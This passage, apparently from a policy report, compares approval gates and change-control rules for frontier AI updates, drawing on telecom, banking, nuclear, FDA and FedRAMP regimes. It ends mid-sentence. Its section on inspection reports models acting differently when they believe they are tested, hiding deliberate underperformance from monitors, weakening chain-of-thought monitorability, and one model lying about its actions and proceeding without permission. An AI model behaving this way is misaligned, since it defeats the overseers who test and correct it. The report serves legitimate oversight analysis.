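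Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, estimated what customers lost. He treats a service that nobody can buy as one whose price is so high that nobody wants it, and calls the lowest such price the virtual price, $p^*$. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the yearly gain to consumers from having the service is the area of a triangle:

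$$CS = \tfrac{1}{2}\,q\,(p^* - p)$$

Here $q$ is the number of subscribers and $p$ the price they actually pay per year.

To find $p^*$, Hausman estimated how strongly demand responds to price from sales of voice mail in 18 states from 1991 to 1994, where the price ranged from $2.80 to $11 a month. High demand in a state can push up the price there, so he used prices in other states to isolate the differences that came from costs. A 1% higher price cut subscriptions by about 1.6%. With a straight-line demand curve, this implies a virtual price of about $13 a month, against an actual price of about $8. Sixteen million subscribers who each gain half of the $5 difference every month gain $480 million a year in total. Hausman considers this a lower bound. His preferred curve allows for some customers who value the service far more, and gives $1.27 billion for 1994.

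The delay in cellular telephone service cost much more. The technology was ready in the early 1970s, but American service began in 1983, after Scandinavia and Japan already had it. The FCC had spent years deciding whether to license AT&T alone, its rivals, or both. Hausman used prices and subscriptions in the 30 largest metropolitan areas to estimate that the gain from cellular service was between $24 billion and $50 billion a year, and that the delay cost close to $100 billion in total.

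When the paper came out, the economist Ariel Pakes objected that its method relies on demand at prices nobody has observed, so the estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the demand curve. The estimates for voice mail also left out answering machines, its obvious rival, as a separate product. Pakes still found the lower bounds believable and thought the losses were large enough to serve as a "wake-up call" to the FCC. He also noted that Hausman had not counted the companies' lost profits or the inventions that people never attempted because they expected delay.

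Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, questioned Hausman's assumptions about what would have happened without the delay. Hausman had assumed that earlier cellular service would have cost 50% more than it did in 1994. Rosston thought the difference might be far larger, since handsets alone cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. He also argued that the FCC would have licensed a single operator had it decided in the mid-1970s, but by waiting it ended up with two competing ones. The refusal on voice mail, he added, may have been a bargaining tool to make the telephone companies open their networks. Hausman answered that consumers are "the ultimate pawns" in such bargaining. He was not a neutral party, since he had testified for the local telephone companies in an FCC proceeding about opening their networks to competitors.

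*Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* examined Indiana's move away from setting rates by the formula. After the change, new services appeared three times as often, and the expected delay for approval fell almost to zero. The study covers one state and counts services without measuring their value, but the effect it found is in the same direction as Hausman's.

This is good evidence that telecommunications was a fast-moving industry under slow regulation, and that product-by-product permission did damage there. It is a weaker guide to how much harm approval would do in AI. Hausman valued the loss of a whole service, whereas holding back an update deprives users only of its improvements over the old version, and only while the hold lasts. The FCC's delays also came from disputes over who should be allowed into a market and how to stop hidden subsidies. Nobody thought that voice mail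 might help someone build a weapon, so Hausman had no reason to estimate the danger avoided by delay. A similar calculation for AI would need that estimate, and the result might depend mostly on it.

### Guidance for models that stay put

Bank regulators have long supervised the mathematical models that banks use to decide on loans, detect fraud and estimate losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing these models, known as SR 11-7. It asked banks to validate, monitor and document them. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, describes the arrangement as named accountability, in which each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. The piece traces the guidance to the 2008 financial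 crisis, when banks had relied on models that underestimated how badly markets could move together.

On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new text keeps the three main practices and adapts them to how much each model matters to the bank. Validation normally comes before first use. A bank that urgently needs a model sooner should limit its use or monitor it more closely. How often to validate a model depends partly on how often and how much it changes.

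A footnote then excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". This is strong evidence for critics of borrowed oversight, because bank supervisors, whom the other side describes as used to speed, are declining to apply their own method to these technologies.

Banks still have some duties, because the same footnote leaves them to work out suitable controls under their general risk management. The guidance as a whole is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, but they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poorly managed models. American Banker predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests its AI tools and who is responsible for them. It describes networks of agents, where one system's mistake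 becomes another's input, as a greater concern than any single model.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments and would not by itself impose a rule.

The reason in the footnote is less convincing than it seems. A rule that ties validation to the scope of changes doesn't require a model to stay still, and the OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that the old guidance did not require them to validate every year. The harder problem is probably that validation centers on comparing a model's predictions with what happened, and a chatbot's answer to an open question often has no such outcome to check it against. A credit model's prediction can be checked because the borrower eventually defaults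 or doesn't.

SR 26-2 acknowledges that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methods, even for a conventional model. The bank should still test the product and keep monitoring it, but if the product is AI, the bank can easily miss a change like those Anthropic made to Claude Code without renaming it.

### How much of the contrast survives

Regulated industries can change quickly, though the kind of change differs from case to case. Silicon Valley Bank's size and funding changed quickly, but its business of taking deposits and buying bonds was an old one, and officials could follow the change in reports they already received. An update to a frontier model may change what the product can do, and that change may not appear in any standard report. The telephone network is a closer parallel, because its technology outgrew the FCC's categories and the regulator needed years to find better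 ones.

The claim that these industries are well understood holds up better than the claim that they are slow. Silicon Valley Bank failed even though interest-rate risk is one of the oldest problems in banking, but its supervisors' mistakes concerned a danger they could name and roughly calculate. An AI supervisor could make the same mistakes in using evidence while knowing much less about what to look for.

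The tools that performed worst all relied on little changing between one decision and the next: a stress test scheduled for 2024, a rating based on the previous autumn's examinations, a category defined by the technology of its time, and a permission required for each new service. Continuous monitoring was better at detecting trouble. In December 2022 the bank's supervisors warned senior officials in a memo that customers had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and in February 2023 staff named the bank to the Board as an example of "significant safety and soundness risks". Nobody had a deadline for acting on either warning. For a frontier AI company, it would make sense to start reviews when something changes instead of on a set date, and to give both the supervisor and the company a deadline for responding.

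## Deciding which updates need approval before release

If officials are to start a review after every important change, someone has to decide which changes are important. An approval gate is a blunt method that holds a product back until officials approve its release. Change control sets rules in advance for which changes need approval, which need only notice and which need neither. In the summer of 2026, American law had no approval gate for AI models, but the government came close to running one.

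### Approval without a licensing law

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI security. According to MeriTalk, it required agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Under one clause, the order did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

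Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described the national security concerns behind the order as undefined. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, probably because it couldn't quickly check each user's nationality. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

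On June 26 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It said the government had asked for this and knew who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, which put the wide release about two weeks after the preview.

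The Center for American Progress (2026) argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. The think tank is progressive and hostile to the administration, and its claim that OpenAI gave way because of what had happened to Anthropic is an inference, though a plausible one. It accepts that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate but objects to the procedure. The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it, so a president could hold back one company's model and allow a rival's without giving reasons. The think tank wants Congress to grant a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

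The improvised system was quick. It held one model for 19 days and limited another for 12, both less than the 30 days that a leading bill would allow for a first review. But two cases are little evidence, and developers cannot prepare for an unpublished test. Both interventions also concerned newly launched models, and neither produced a rule for later updates.

### What a formal gate would cover

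Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and companies would need its approval before releasing one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Two other bills, the SAFE AI and FRONTIER Acts, would also let the government block dangerous models.

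The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, has a narrower purpose. Developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to review the model and could extend the review by another 30. A company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but it could deploy the model if the government missed its deadline.

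The bill applies to a model's first release and also to deployment after "substantial modifications", the legal term for changes large enough to trigger new duties. This makes it the more relevant proposal for a model that keeps changing, but also the harder one to run. The Commerce Department would have to write regulations that define whether a month of further post-training is substantial. A low threshold would make many routine updates wait up to 60 days, while a high one would exempt most changes made between launches.

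Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different kind of delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He is concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their own successors. He wants a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. An agency could lengthen the period. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Separately, he wants the government to be able to block releases, training and internal deployment when the risk to the public is unacceptable.

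Unlike a review before public release, a waiting period covers versions that never leave the company. It also cannot create a backlog, because it ends on schedule whether or not an official is free. But a sixty-day wait only gives people time to examine the model. If nobody does, the wait just postpones the danger.

The length of the waiting period also matters. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and its more capable successor, Fable 5.1, 84 days apart. A 90-day wait from the launch of Fable 5 would have prevented it from contributing to Fable 5.1 at all, while a 60-day wait would have left 24 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributed the gap between what Amodei recommends and what his company does to pressure from investors and competitors.

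The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors a pause in AI research, has modeled the effect of such a wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of very wide distributions, and they assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental model improvement. The last assumption is generous, since Amodei's wait covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", and somebody has to decide which models those are.

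Two of Lifland's colleagues, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, reject case-by-case approval. They think it is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, and they think companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval" (Common Dreams, 2026). Lifland still wants the government to have the power to block models. He expects contested judgments and many problems, but prefers them to trusting companies to judge their own products.

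### Why the drug model fits poorly

People who call for an "FDA for AI" are thinking of how the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, identify the core of that system as the regulator's power to require tests and its power to decide from the results whether a company may proceed. The veto gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would and to test in the way the regulator wants, and the tests give the regulator a basis for its decision. Drug companies also behave well because their profits depend on future approvals. A frontier AI company that launches a model every few weeks would have at least as strong a reason to stay on good terms with its regulator.

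Carpenter and Ezell list several conditions that let the FDA use these powers, and most are hard to meet for frontier AI.

Drug regulators have a clear unit to regulate, because a drug remains the same molecule after approval. Developers, customers and others along the distribution chain can alter an AI model by further training, or build software around it that changes what it can do, so it is unclear when a change creates a new unit. This also makes evidence harder to collect. Reports from thousands of patients can be combined because they all took the same substance, but an incident report about an AI model in March may be of little use for judging the version on sale in June.

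A second condition is that testers know what to look for. Drugs strain the liver, for instance, so researchers have long had ways to measure liver damage and estimate its probability. With AI, nobody can be confident of having listed all the harms, let alone of knowing how likely they are. Testers tend to examine dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell recall that stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Models may also behave better during a test than in use.

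The regulator must also be able to see that development and testing are happening. A drug trial involves hospitals, registries and outside statisticians, whereas an AI company can train and test a model with few outsiders noticing. Unlike a shelved drug, an unreleased model may still pose a risk, because a thief can copy its weights. Some of these difficulties may be temporary. Large training runs use so much computing power that data center operators could report them, and if only a few companies can afford such runs, officials will have few companies to watch.

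Even the FDA struggles to get companies to finish testing a drug once it is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, for which companies had promised 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. An approval process that let companies release AI models on condition of further testing could have the same problem, since a company's incentive to finish the tests fades once the product is out.

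Carpenter and Ezell propose building up to approval through lighter rules, as the FDA did. A 1906 federal law let officials inspect drugs already on the market and remove them. As pharmacology and statistics improved, federal rules began to require review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning from registration, reporting of test results and incidents, and the standardization of evaluation methods. They admit that learning gradually has a weakness, because the first severe accident could be hard to recover from.

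This order seems right for most kinds of harm, but the argument for it is weaker for the few dangers officials can already name, such as help with cyberattacks. To check whether a model can break into a well-defended network, the NSA needs a good test and enough people to run it, but not a complete theory of AI risk.

### When the number of reviewers decides the delay

A shortage of reviewers may delay releases well beyond a 30-day statutory review period. Anthropic launched six models in the 111 days from June 9 to September 28, 2026. If each had been submitted for review on its launch date, a single team reviewing them one at a time would have needed at least 180 days. The team would have finished the sixth at least 69 days after receiving it, more than twice the statutory period, and the delay would have kept growing if launches continued at that pace.

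A simple formula shows how many teams a gate needs. If $\lambda$ is the number of models that arrive per day and $S$ the number of days a team spends on each, the average number of teams at work is

$$a = \lambda S.$$

For Anthropic alone, $a = (5/111) \times 30 \approx 1.35$, so one team would never catch up, but two could. If five companies launched at the same pace, $a$ would be about 6.8, and the government would need at least seven teams.

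Seven would barely be enough, since companies do not space their launches evenly and a team that has nothing to do this week cannot save the time for a busy one. A standard approximation from queueing theory gives the long-run average wait, if models arrive at random and every review takes exactly 30 days:

| Review teams | Average wait before the review starts | Average total delay |
|---|---|---|
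| 7 | about 55 days | about 85 days |
| 8 | about 7 days | about 37 days |
| 10 | about 1 day | about 31 days |

With seven teams, most of the delay comes from the queue, and hiring an eighth cuts it by more than half. With ten, almost all the delay comes from the review, and more staff would help only if they shortened each review. The real numbers would differ, since other companies launch less often than Anthropic and a cheaper version of a known model should take less than 30 days to check.

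The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for frontier AI law, argues that an approval requirement is only as effective as the agency's capacity to carry it out. CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, would therefore need staff and tools that keep pace with every frontier release. The blueprint relied on private assessors, whom the government would have to organize from scratch. The institute thinks a government team might be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier companies. Gottheimer also thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances for this work.

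Under the American AI Security Act, a company may deploy a model if the government misses its deadline, so a shortage of NSA reviewers would lead to unreviewed releases rather than delays. This rule keeps an idle office from holding companies up, but it also makes unreviewed releases most likely when several companies launch models at once.

### Rules that sort changes in advance

Regulators in other fields stopped trying to approve every change long ago. The best-developed alternative is the American rule for nuclear power plants, 10 CFR 50.59. Every plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents that its designers considered. When the operator wants to alter equipment or a procedure, it works through these steps:

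1. It checks whether the change requires an amendment to the technical specifications, the operating limits in the plant's license. If so, it must apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and wait.
2. It checks whether the change affects anything the safety report describes. Many changes do not, and the operator can drop them from the process with a short explanation.
3. It tests the rest against eight criteria. Four ask whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident or equipment failure that the report already covers. Two ask whether it would create a new type of accident, or a failure with a new kind of result. The last two concern the design limits of the barriers that hold in radioactive material and the calculation methods behind the safety analysis.
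4. If the answer to any of the eight is yes, the operator needs the NRC's approval first. If all are no, it can proceed. It keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary of such changes at least every two years.

The fifth criterion, on new types of accident, transfers well to AI. For example, giving a model permission to send email allows a type of accident that could not happen when it could only read email.

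The NRC's system depends on the operator answering correctly. In 2010 and 2011 Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at the San Onofre plant. It sought amendments for some related changes, but concluded from the eight criteria that it could install the redesigned equipment without prior approval. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked. Inspectors then found that thousands of tubes had worn prematurely, partly because the manufacturer's computer model had underestimated the speed of the steam. The plant never restarted. In 2014 the NRC's inspector general found that agency inspectors had missed weaknesses in the company's evaluation when they reviewed it in 2009.

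The FDA applies a more restrictive idea to medical devices that contain AI. Under a law that Congress passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The FDA's 2024 guidance describes its three parts:

- The first is a list of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- A protocol comes next, with the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results that the new version must reach.
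- The last part assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another.

The FDA approves the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without another application if it follows the protocol and the new version passes. For example, a plan for software that looks for tumors in scans might allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner, as long as the software finds at least as many tumors as before in a fixed set of test scans. A version that also claimed to find fractures would fall outside the plan. One early plan, authorized in 2020, covered Caption Guidance, software that helps nurses and others take ultrasound pictures of the heart.

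The method works very well for frequent updates, because officials do their work once and the company can then update as often as it likes. Its weakness for frontier models is that the company must list changes and tests in advance. A company could probably write a useful plan for adjusting a safety filter, but writing one for general post-training would be much harder, because a single run can affect everything the model does.

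FedRAMP, the program that checks the security of cloud services for the US government, used to require officials' approval before a provider made a significant change. Its 2025 standard on significant changes mostly replaced approval with notice. Providers don't have to report routine, recurring work such as ordinary patches. For an "adaptive" change, which improves a service without altering its basic risk, they notify customers within 10 business days after finishing. For a "transformative" change, they send initial plans at least 30 business days ahead and final plans at least 10 business days ahead, then report again when the change and its checks are complete. They should also let agencies opt out of transformative changes where feasible. A provider needs a new assessment to change the level of sensitivity its service is cleared for.

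The notice period still gives customers time to object, and the work can go ahead if the official does not respond. But thirty business days is six weeks, longer than the NSA's proposed first review, so advance notice is not always the faster method.

The Pentagon's continuous authorization to operate goes further and approves the team that makes the changes. An ordinary authorization for a computer system lasts up to three years and describes the system at one moment. A 2022 Pentagon memorandum let authorizing officials grant a standing authorization instead if the software team meets three conditions. The team must continuously show officials the state of its security controls, be able to detect and respond to attacks as they happen, and build its software through an approved, largely automated process that tests each change for security. The authorization has no expiry date, but officials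 can withdraw it if the team exceeds the agreed level of risk. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained an early version in 2018.

A standing authorization comes closest to matching the pace at which AI companies work. A frontier developer could get one for its release process and lose it after a serious failure. But the Pentagon's automated tests check code for known kinds of flaws, while an AI company's tests would have to detect changes in a model's behavior. The prompt line that shortened Claude's messages passed Anthropic's internal tests, so a standing authorization would have allowed its release.

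### How California and the EU treat a modified model

Lawmakers have so far preferred disclosure to licensing. OpenAI advocated licenses for powerful models in 2023, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that companies should write and publish safety frameworks. Disclosure laws still need a rule about modified models, and California and the EU have chosen very different ones.

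Under California's SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The largest developers must also include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide what qualifies. No one has to approve the report, so SB 53 can delay an update only for as long as the report takes to write. A developer that adopts a very loose definition must publish it, which exposes the definition to criticism but does not make it invalid.

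Under the EU's AI Act, who makes a change matters more than how large it is. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's life as starting with the large pre-training run, and they count anything the same company later does to it, before or after release, as part of the same model. On this reading, the five major updates that OpenAI shipped to GPT-4o would all concern one model, and the company's duties would continue even if it called an update minor.

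A company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification is very large. The guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original, which is $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations for a model trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$. Hardly any customer would use more than that. The threshold keeps thousands of small businesses from having to comply with rules meant for frontier developers, but it is a poor measure of danger because a far smaller training run could remove a model's safety training.

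The EU's Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply, contains something close to change control. A signatory must write a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and update it when the company has reason to believe that a change has materially undermined that explanation. If the change is deliberate, the company must finish the assessment before offering the new version on the market. In most cases, it must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

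Like the nuclear rule and unlike SB 53, the code compares each change with the argument for safety. It also shares the nuclear rule's weakness, because the company judges whether the argument still holds. The AI Act has a separate rule for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit. Under that rule, changes that a provider planned and documented in its first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This is nearly the FDA's method, but it applies to the systems that companies build on frontier models, not to the models themselves. The duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027.

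### Five updates under each system

The difference between the gate and the change control is easiest to see with particular updates. The gate here is the one in the American AI Security Act. The change control combines the nuclear, FDA and FedRAMP rules, and requires approval only if a change could create a new type of serious harm or push a dangerous capability past an agreed limit.

| Update | Approval gate | Change control |
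|---|---|---|
| New, more capable model | NSA review of 30 to 60 days | Approval first |
| Update to the model's tone | No review, unless the regulations count it as substantial | Release after agreed tests, then notice |
| Edit to the system prompt | Almost certainly no review | Log entry, with notice if it loosens a safety instruction |
| Access to a new tool | Unclear, because the weights stay the same | Notice in advance, or approval if the tool makes a new type of harm possible |
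| Urgent safety fix | Could wait 30 days or more if it counts as substantial | Release at once, report afterwards |

Both systems would require approval before a company releases its most capable model yet. The company can hardly argue that such a model falls within the limits of an earlier review, and it can plan for 30 days of review when training took months. Change control could allow a cheaper model with the same abilities to be released with notice, though officials would want to consider how many more people will use it.

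Approval rules differ most in how they treat tools and urgent fixes. A rule that applies to models does little to control new tool permissions, which may matter more than a month of training. Requiring approval may also do harm by delaying an urgent fix. When a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, OpenAI undid it within days, first by editing the prompt and then by rolling the update back. If either step had needed a 30-day review, the faulty model would have stayed in use for a month.

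Change control would not have prevented that episode, though. Under a rule allowing release after agreed tests, the update would still have gone out unless someone had thought to test for flattery.

### Where change control goes wrong

The company classifies its own changes, and it usually wants to release them. San Onofre shows that a company can get this wrong even in an industry with eight detailed criteria and inspectors who know the equipment. AI companies have vaguer criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. His example is Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy. He also thinks the reports companies now publish are often revealing, so he argues that self-reporting works while companies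 act in good faith but offers little protection once they stop. Officials could reclassify a sample of the "minor" changes themselves and set the penalty for misclassification higher than what a company gains by selling a few weeks earlier.

Small changes also add up. Suppose officials reviewed a model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of attempts, and the rule demands approval for any rise of more than 5 points. The company makes six updates, each of which adds 4 points. No single update needs approval, and the model ends at 44%. Let $s_k$ be the score after update $k$, and $s_0$ the score of the version that officials last reviewed. The faulty rule is

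$$s_k - s_{k-1} > 5,$$

and a better one is

$$s_k - s_0 > 5,$$

which would require approval at the second update, when the model reaches 28%. The nuclear rule is closer to the first kind, since operators compare a change with the safety report as they have updated it. The FDA's guidance on ordinary device changes takes the second approach and has manufacturers compare each version with the one the agency last cleared. For frontier models the second is plainly preferable, and it answers much of Kwon and Casper's worry about internal systems that drift through daily adjustments. It works only for abilities that someone measures after every update.

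The choice of baseline makes no difference for effects that no one foresees. The eight nuclear criteria depend on a list of known accidents against which an engineer can judge a new one, and no developer has such a list for a frontier model. Developers could reasonably shift some effort from predicting effects to limiting them. A company could give an update to 1% of users first, watch for problems for a set number of days and then widen the release. OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update missed the problem, so such a trial needs to measure more than whether users like the result.

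Urgent fixes are the easiest of these problems to solve because the older regimes already have rules for them. NRC rules let an operator depart from its license in an emergency if public safety immediately requires it. FedRAMP's standard lets a provider make even a transformative change during an incident and supply the paperwork and assessment afterwards. An AI rule could copy this nearly word for word, but it should define what counts as a fix. Editing a prompt or tightening a filter changes a limited part of the product, whereas new weights released to close one security hole may also change unrelated behavior. The exemption should be broad for filters and prompts and much narrower for retrained models, with a deadline of a few days for the full set of tests.

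## Finding out what an inspector can verify in a frontier model

Change control works only if someone can tell what a change did to the model. Critics of applying utility and bank oversight to AI doubt that officials could, because frontier models are hard to inspect and their risks are new. An AI inspector would lack much of the evidence that bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have.

### Evidence in a bank and in a reactor

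A bank examiner who doubts a loan can open its file, which holds the borrower's income, the value of the collateral and the record of payments. Each of these refers to something outside the bank, such as a tax return or a building, that the examiner can check. For the assets a bank trades, the standard measure is value at risk (VaR). If $L$ is the loss on one trading day, the one-day VaR at 99% confidence is the amount for which

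$$P(L > \text{VaR}) = 0.01.$$

A bank that reports a daily value at risk of $50 million can expect to lose more than that on two or three of about 250 trading days a year. Under international bank rules, supervisors count those days. They accept up to four, and at ten or more they presume that the bank's calculation is wrong. An examiner can apply this check without understanding how the bank reached its figure.

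Reactor accidents are too rare to count, so nuclear engineers calculate core damage frequency as a yearly sum over the kinds of trouble that could lead to one:

$$\text{CDF} = \sum_i f_i\, p_i$$

Here $f_i$ is how many times a year, on average, trouble of type $i$ starts, and $p_i$ is the probability that the safety systems then fail to protect the core. If a plant loses outside power once in 25 years and its backups fail in one such case out of 10,000, this type of trouble adds $4 \times 10^{-6}$ to the sum. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a total of about $10^{-4}$ as a benchmark. An inspector who finds a faulty backup generator can estimate how much the fault raises the total and grade the fault accordingly.

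### Evidence in an AI company

An inspector at a frontier AI company would have four main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What an inspector can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whether the model on sale is the one that someone tested | What the model will do |
| Test scores | That the model can do at least this much | Whether it could do more, or behaves differently in use |
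| Logs | What the model did, if the logs are complete and nobody can alter them | Why it did so, and what it would do in a new situation |
| Written reasoning | Often, what the model was trying to do | Whether the text contains everything that shaped the answer |

Weights are the hardest part of an AI system to interpret. Researchers can link some patterns inside a model to particular ideas, but nobody can read its billions of numbers and work out how it will behave. Weights are also the easiest part to identify, because an inspector can compute a short digital fingerprint of the file and compare it with the fingerprint of the version that testers examined. This would expose a company that changed the weights but kept the model's name, though not one that edited the system prompt.

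Test scores are better evidence of ability than of inability. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt. Clean results are also weak evidence about rare events. If a model does nothing dangerous in $n$ independent trials, an inspector can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. After 3,000 clean trials the bound is 1 in 1,000, so a model that handled a million tasks a day could still do something dangerous 1,000 times a day. The count of clean trials starts again from zero whenever the weights change. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in the trials.

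### Why a good result has become weaker evidence

A model's behavior in an inspector's tests may not show how it behaves in use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from covertly breaking instructions. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of tests before the training and 0.4% afterwards. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they were probably being tested, and experiments showed that this belief itself made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well because they believed they were being tested.

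Tests also miss behavior that nobody thought to look for, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work on one task for a long time and had given to a limited number of employees. It reports that the model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company found these failures by using the model, which poses some difficulty for anyone who wants all the evidence before use begins.

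Some tests have become too easy to measure frontier models reliably. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above that level are unreliable with its current tasks. If a law triggered new duties at a horizon of 40 hours, inspectors would have no reliable way to tell whether a model had reached it.

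Written reasoning was supposed to make up for some of this. Frontier models work through a problem in text, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and companies have other models read that text for signs of trouble. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers helped write a paper that called this a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents, as Gizmodo recalled when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The warning looked well founded by then, because the report released with Astra described a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the model's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

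OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could hide deliberate underperformance in tests and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests with such instructions, and that it found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary text. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning it more reliably does what people intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

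Together, the two findings make the flag counts hard to interpret. OpenAI says its monitors examine the model's actions with tools as well as any available reasoning, so better conduct should lower the number of flags. But the number could also fall if the model put less incriminating material in its reasoning without behaving any better. The improvement is probably real, since other tests point the same way, but an outside inspector who had only the flag counts could not tell how much of the drop came from better conduct.

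Part of the difficulty comes from companies' design choices. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers several times before producing the next word. More of the work can then happen in numbers that no one can read. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might take the design further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead an industry standard on the matter.

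Training can do similar damage by accident. If the software that scores a model's answers also has access to its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. OpenAI discovered that its scoring software had this access in some of its training, and published an analysis that found this had not made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined the evidence from outside and mostly agreed. An inspector could probably check for this kind of access more easily than almost anything about the model's character, because the training setup records what the scoring software had access to.

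Failing a test is still a good reason to hold a model back, although passing one has become a weaker reason to release it. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The company's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pressed ahead without asking permission (quoted in thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Few companies would cancel a product over a false alarm they could easily explain away.

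Officials' tests need checking too. Under the June 2026 executive order on AI security, the director of the National Security Agency sets the classified standard for dangerous cyber capabilities and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake, and proposes that federally funded research centers do the assessments.

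### What a lack of losses takes away

A bank sets money aside for bad loans with a simple product. If $p$ is the probability that a borrower defaults, $g$ the share of the loan the bank then loses, and $A$ the amount lent, the expected loss is

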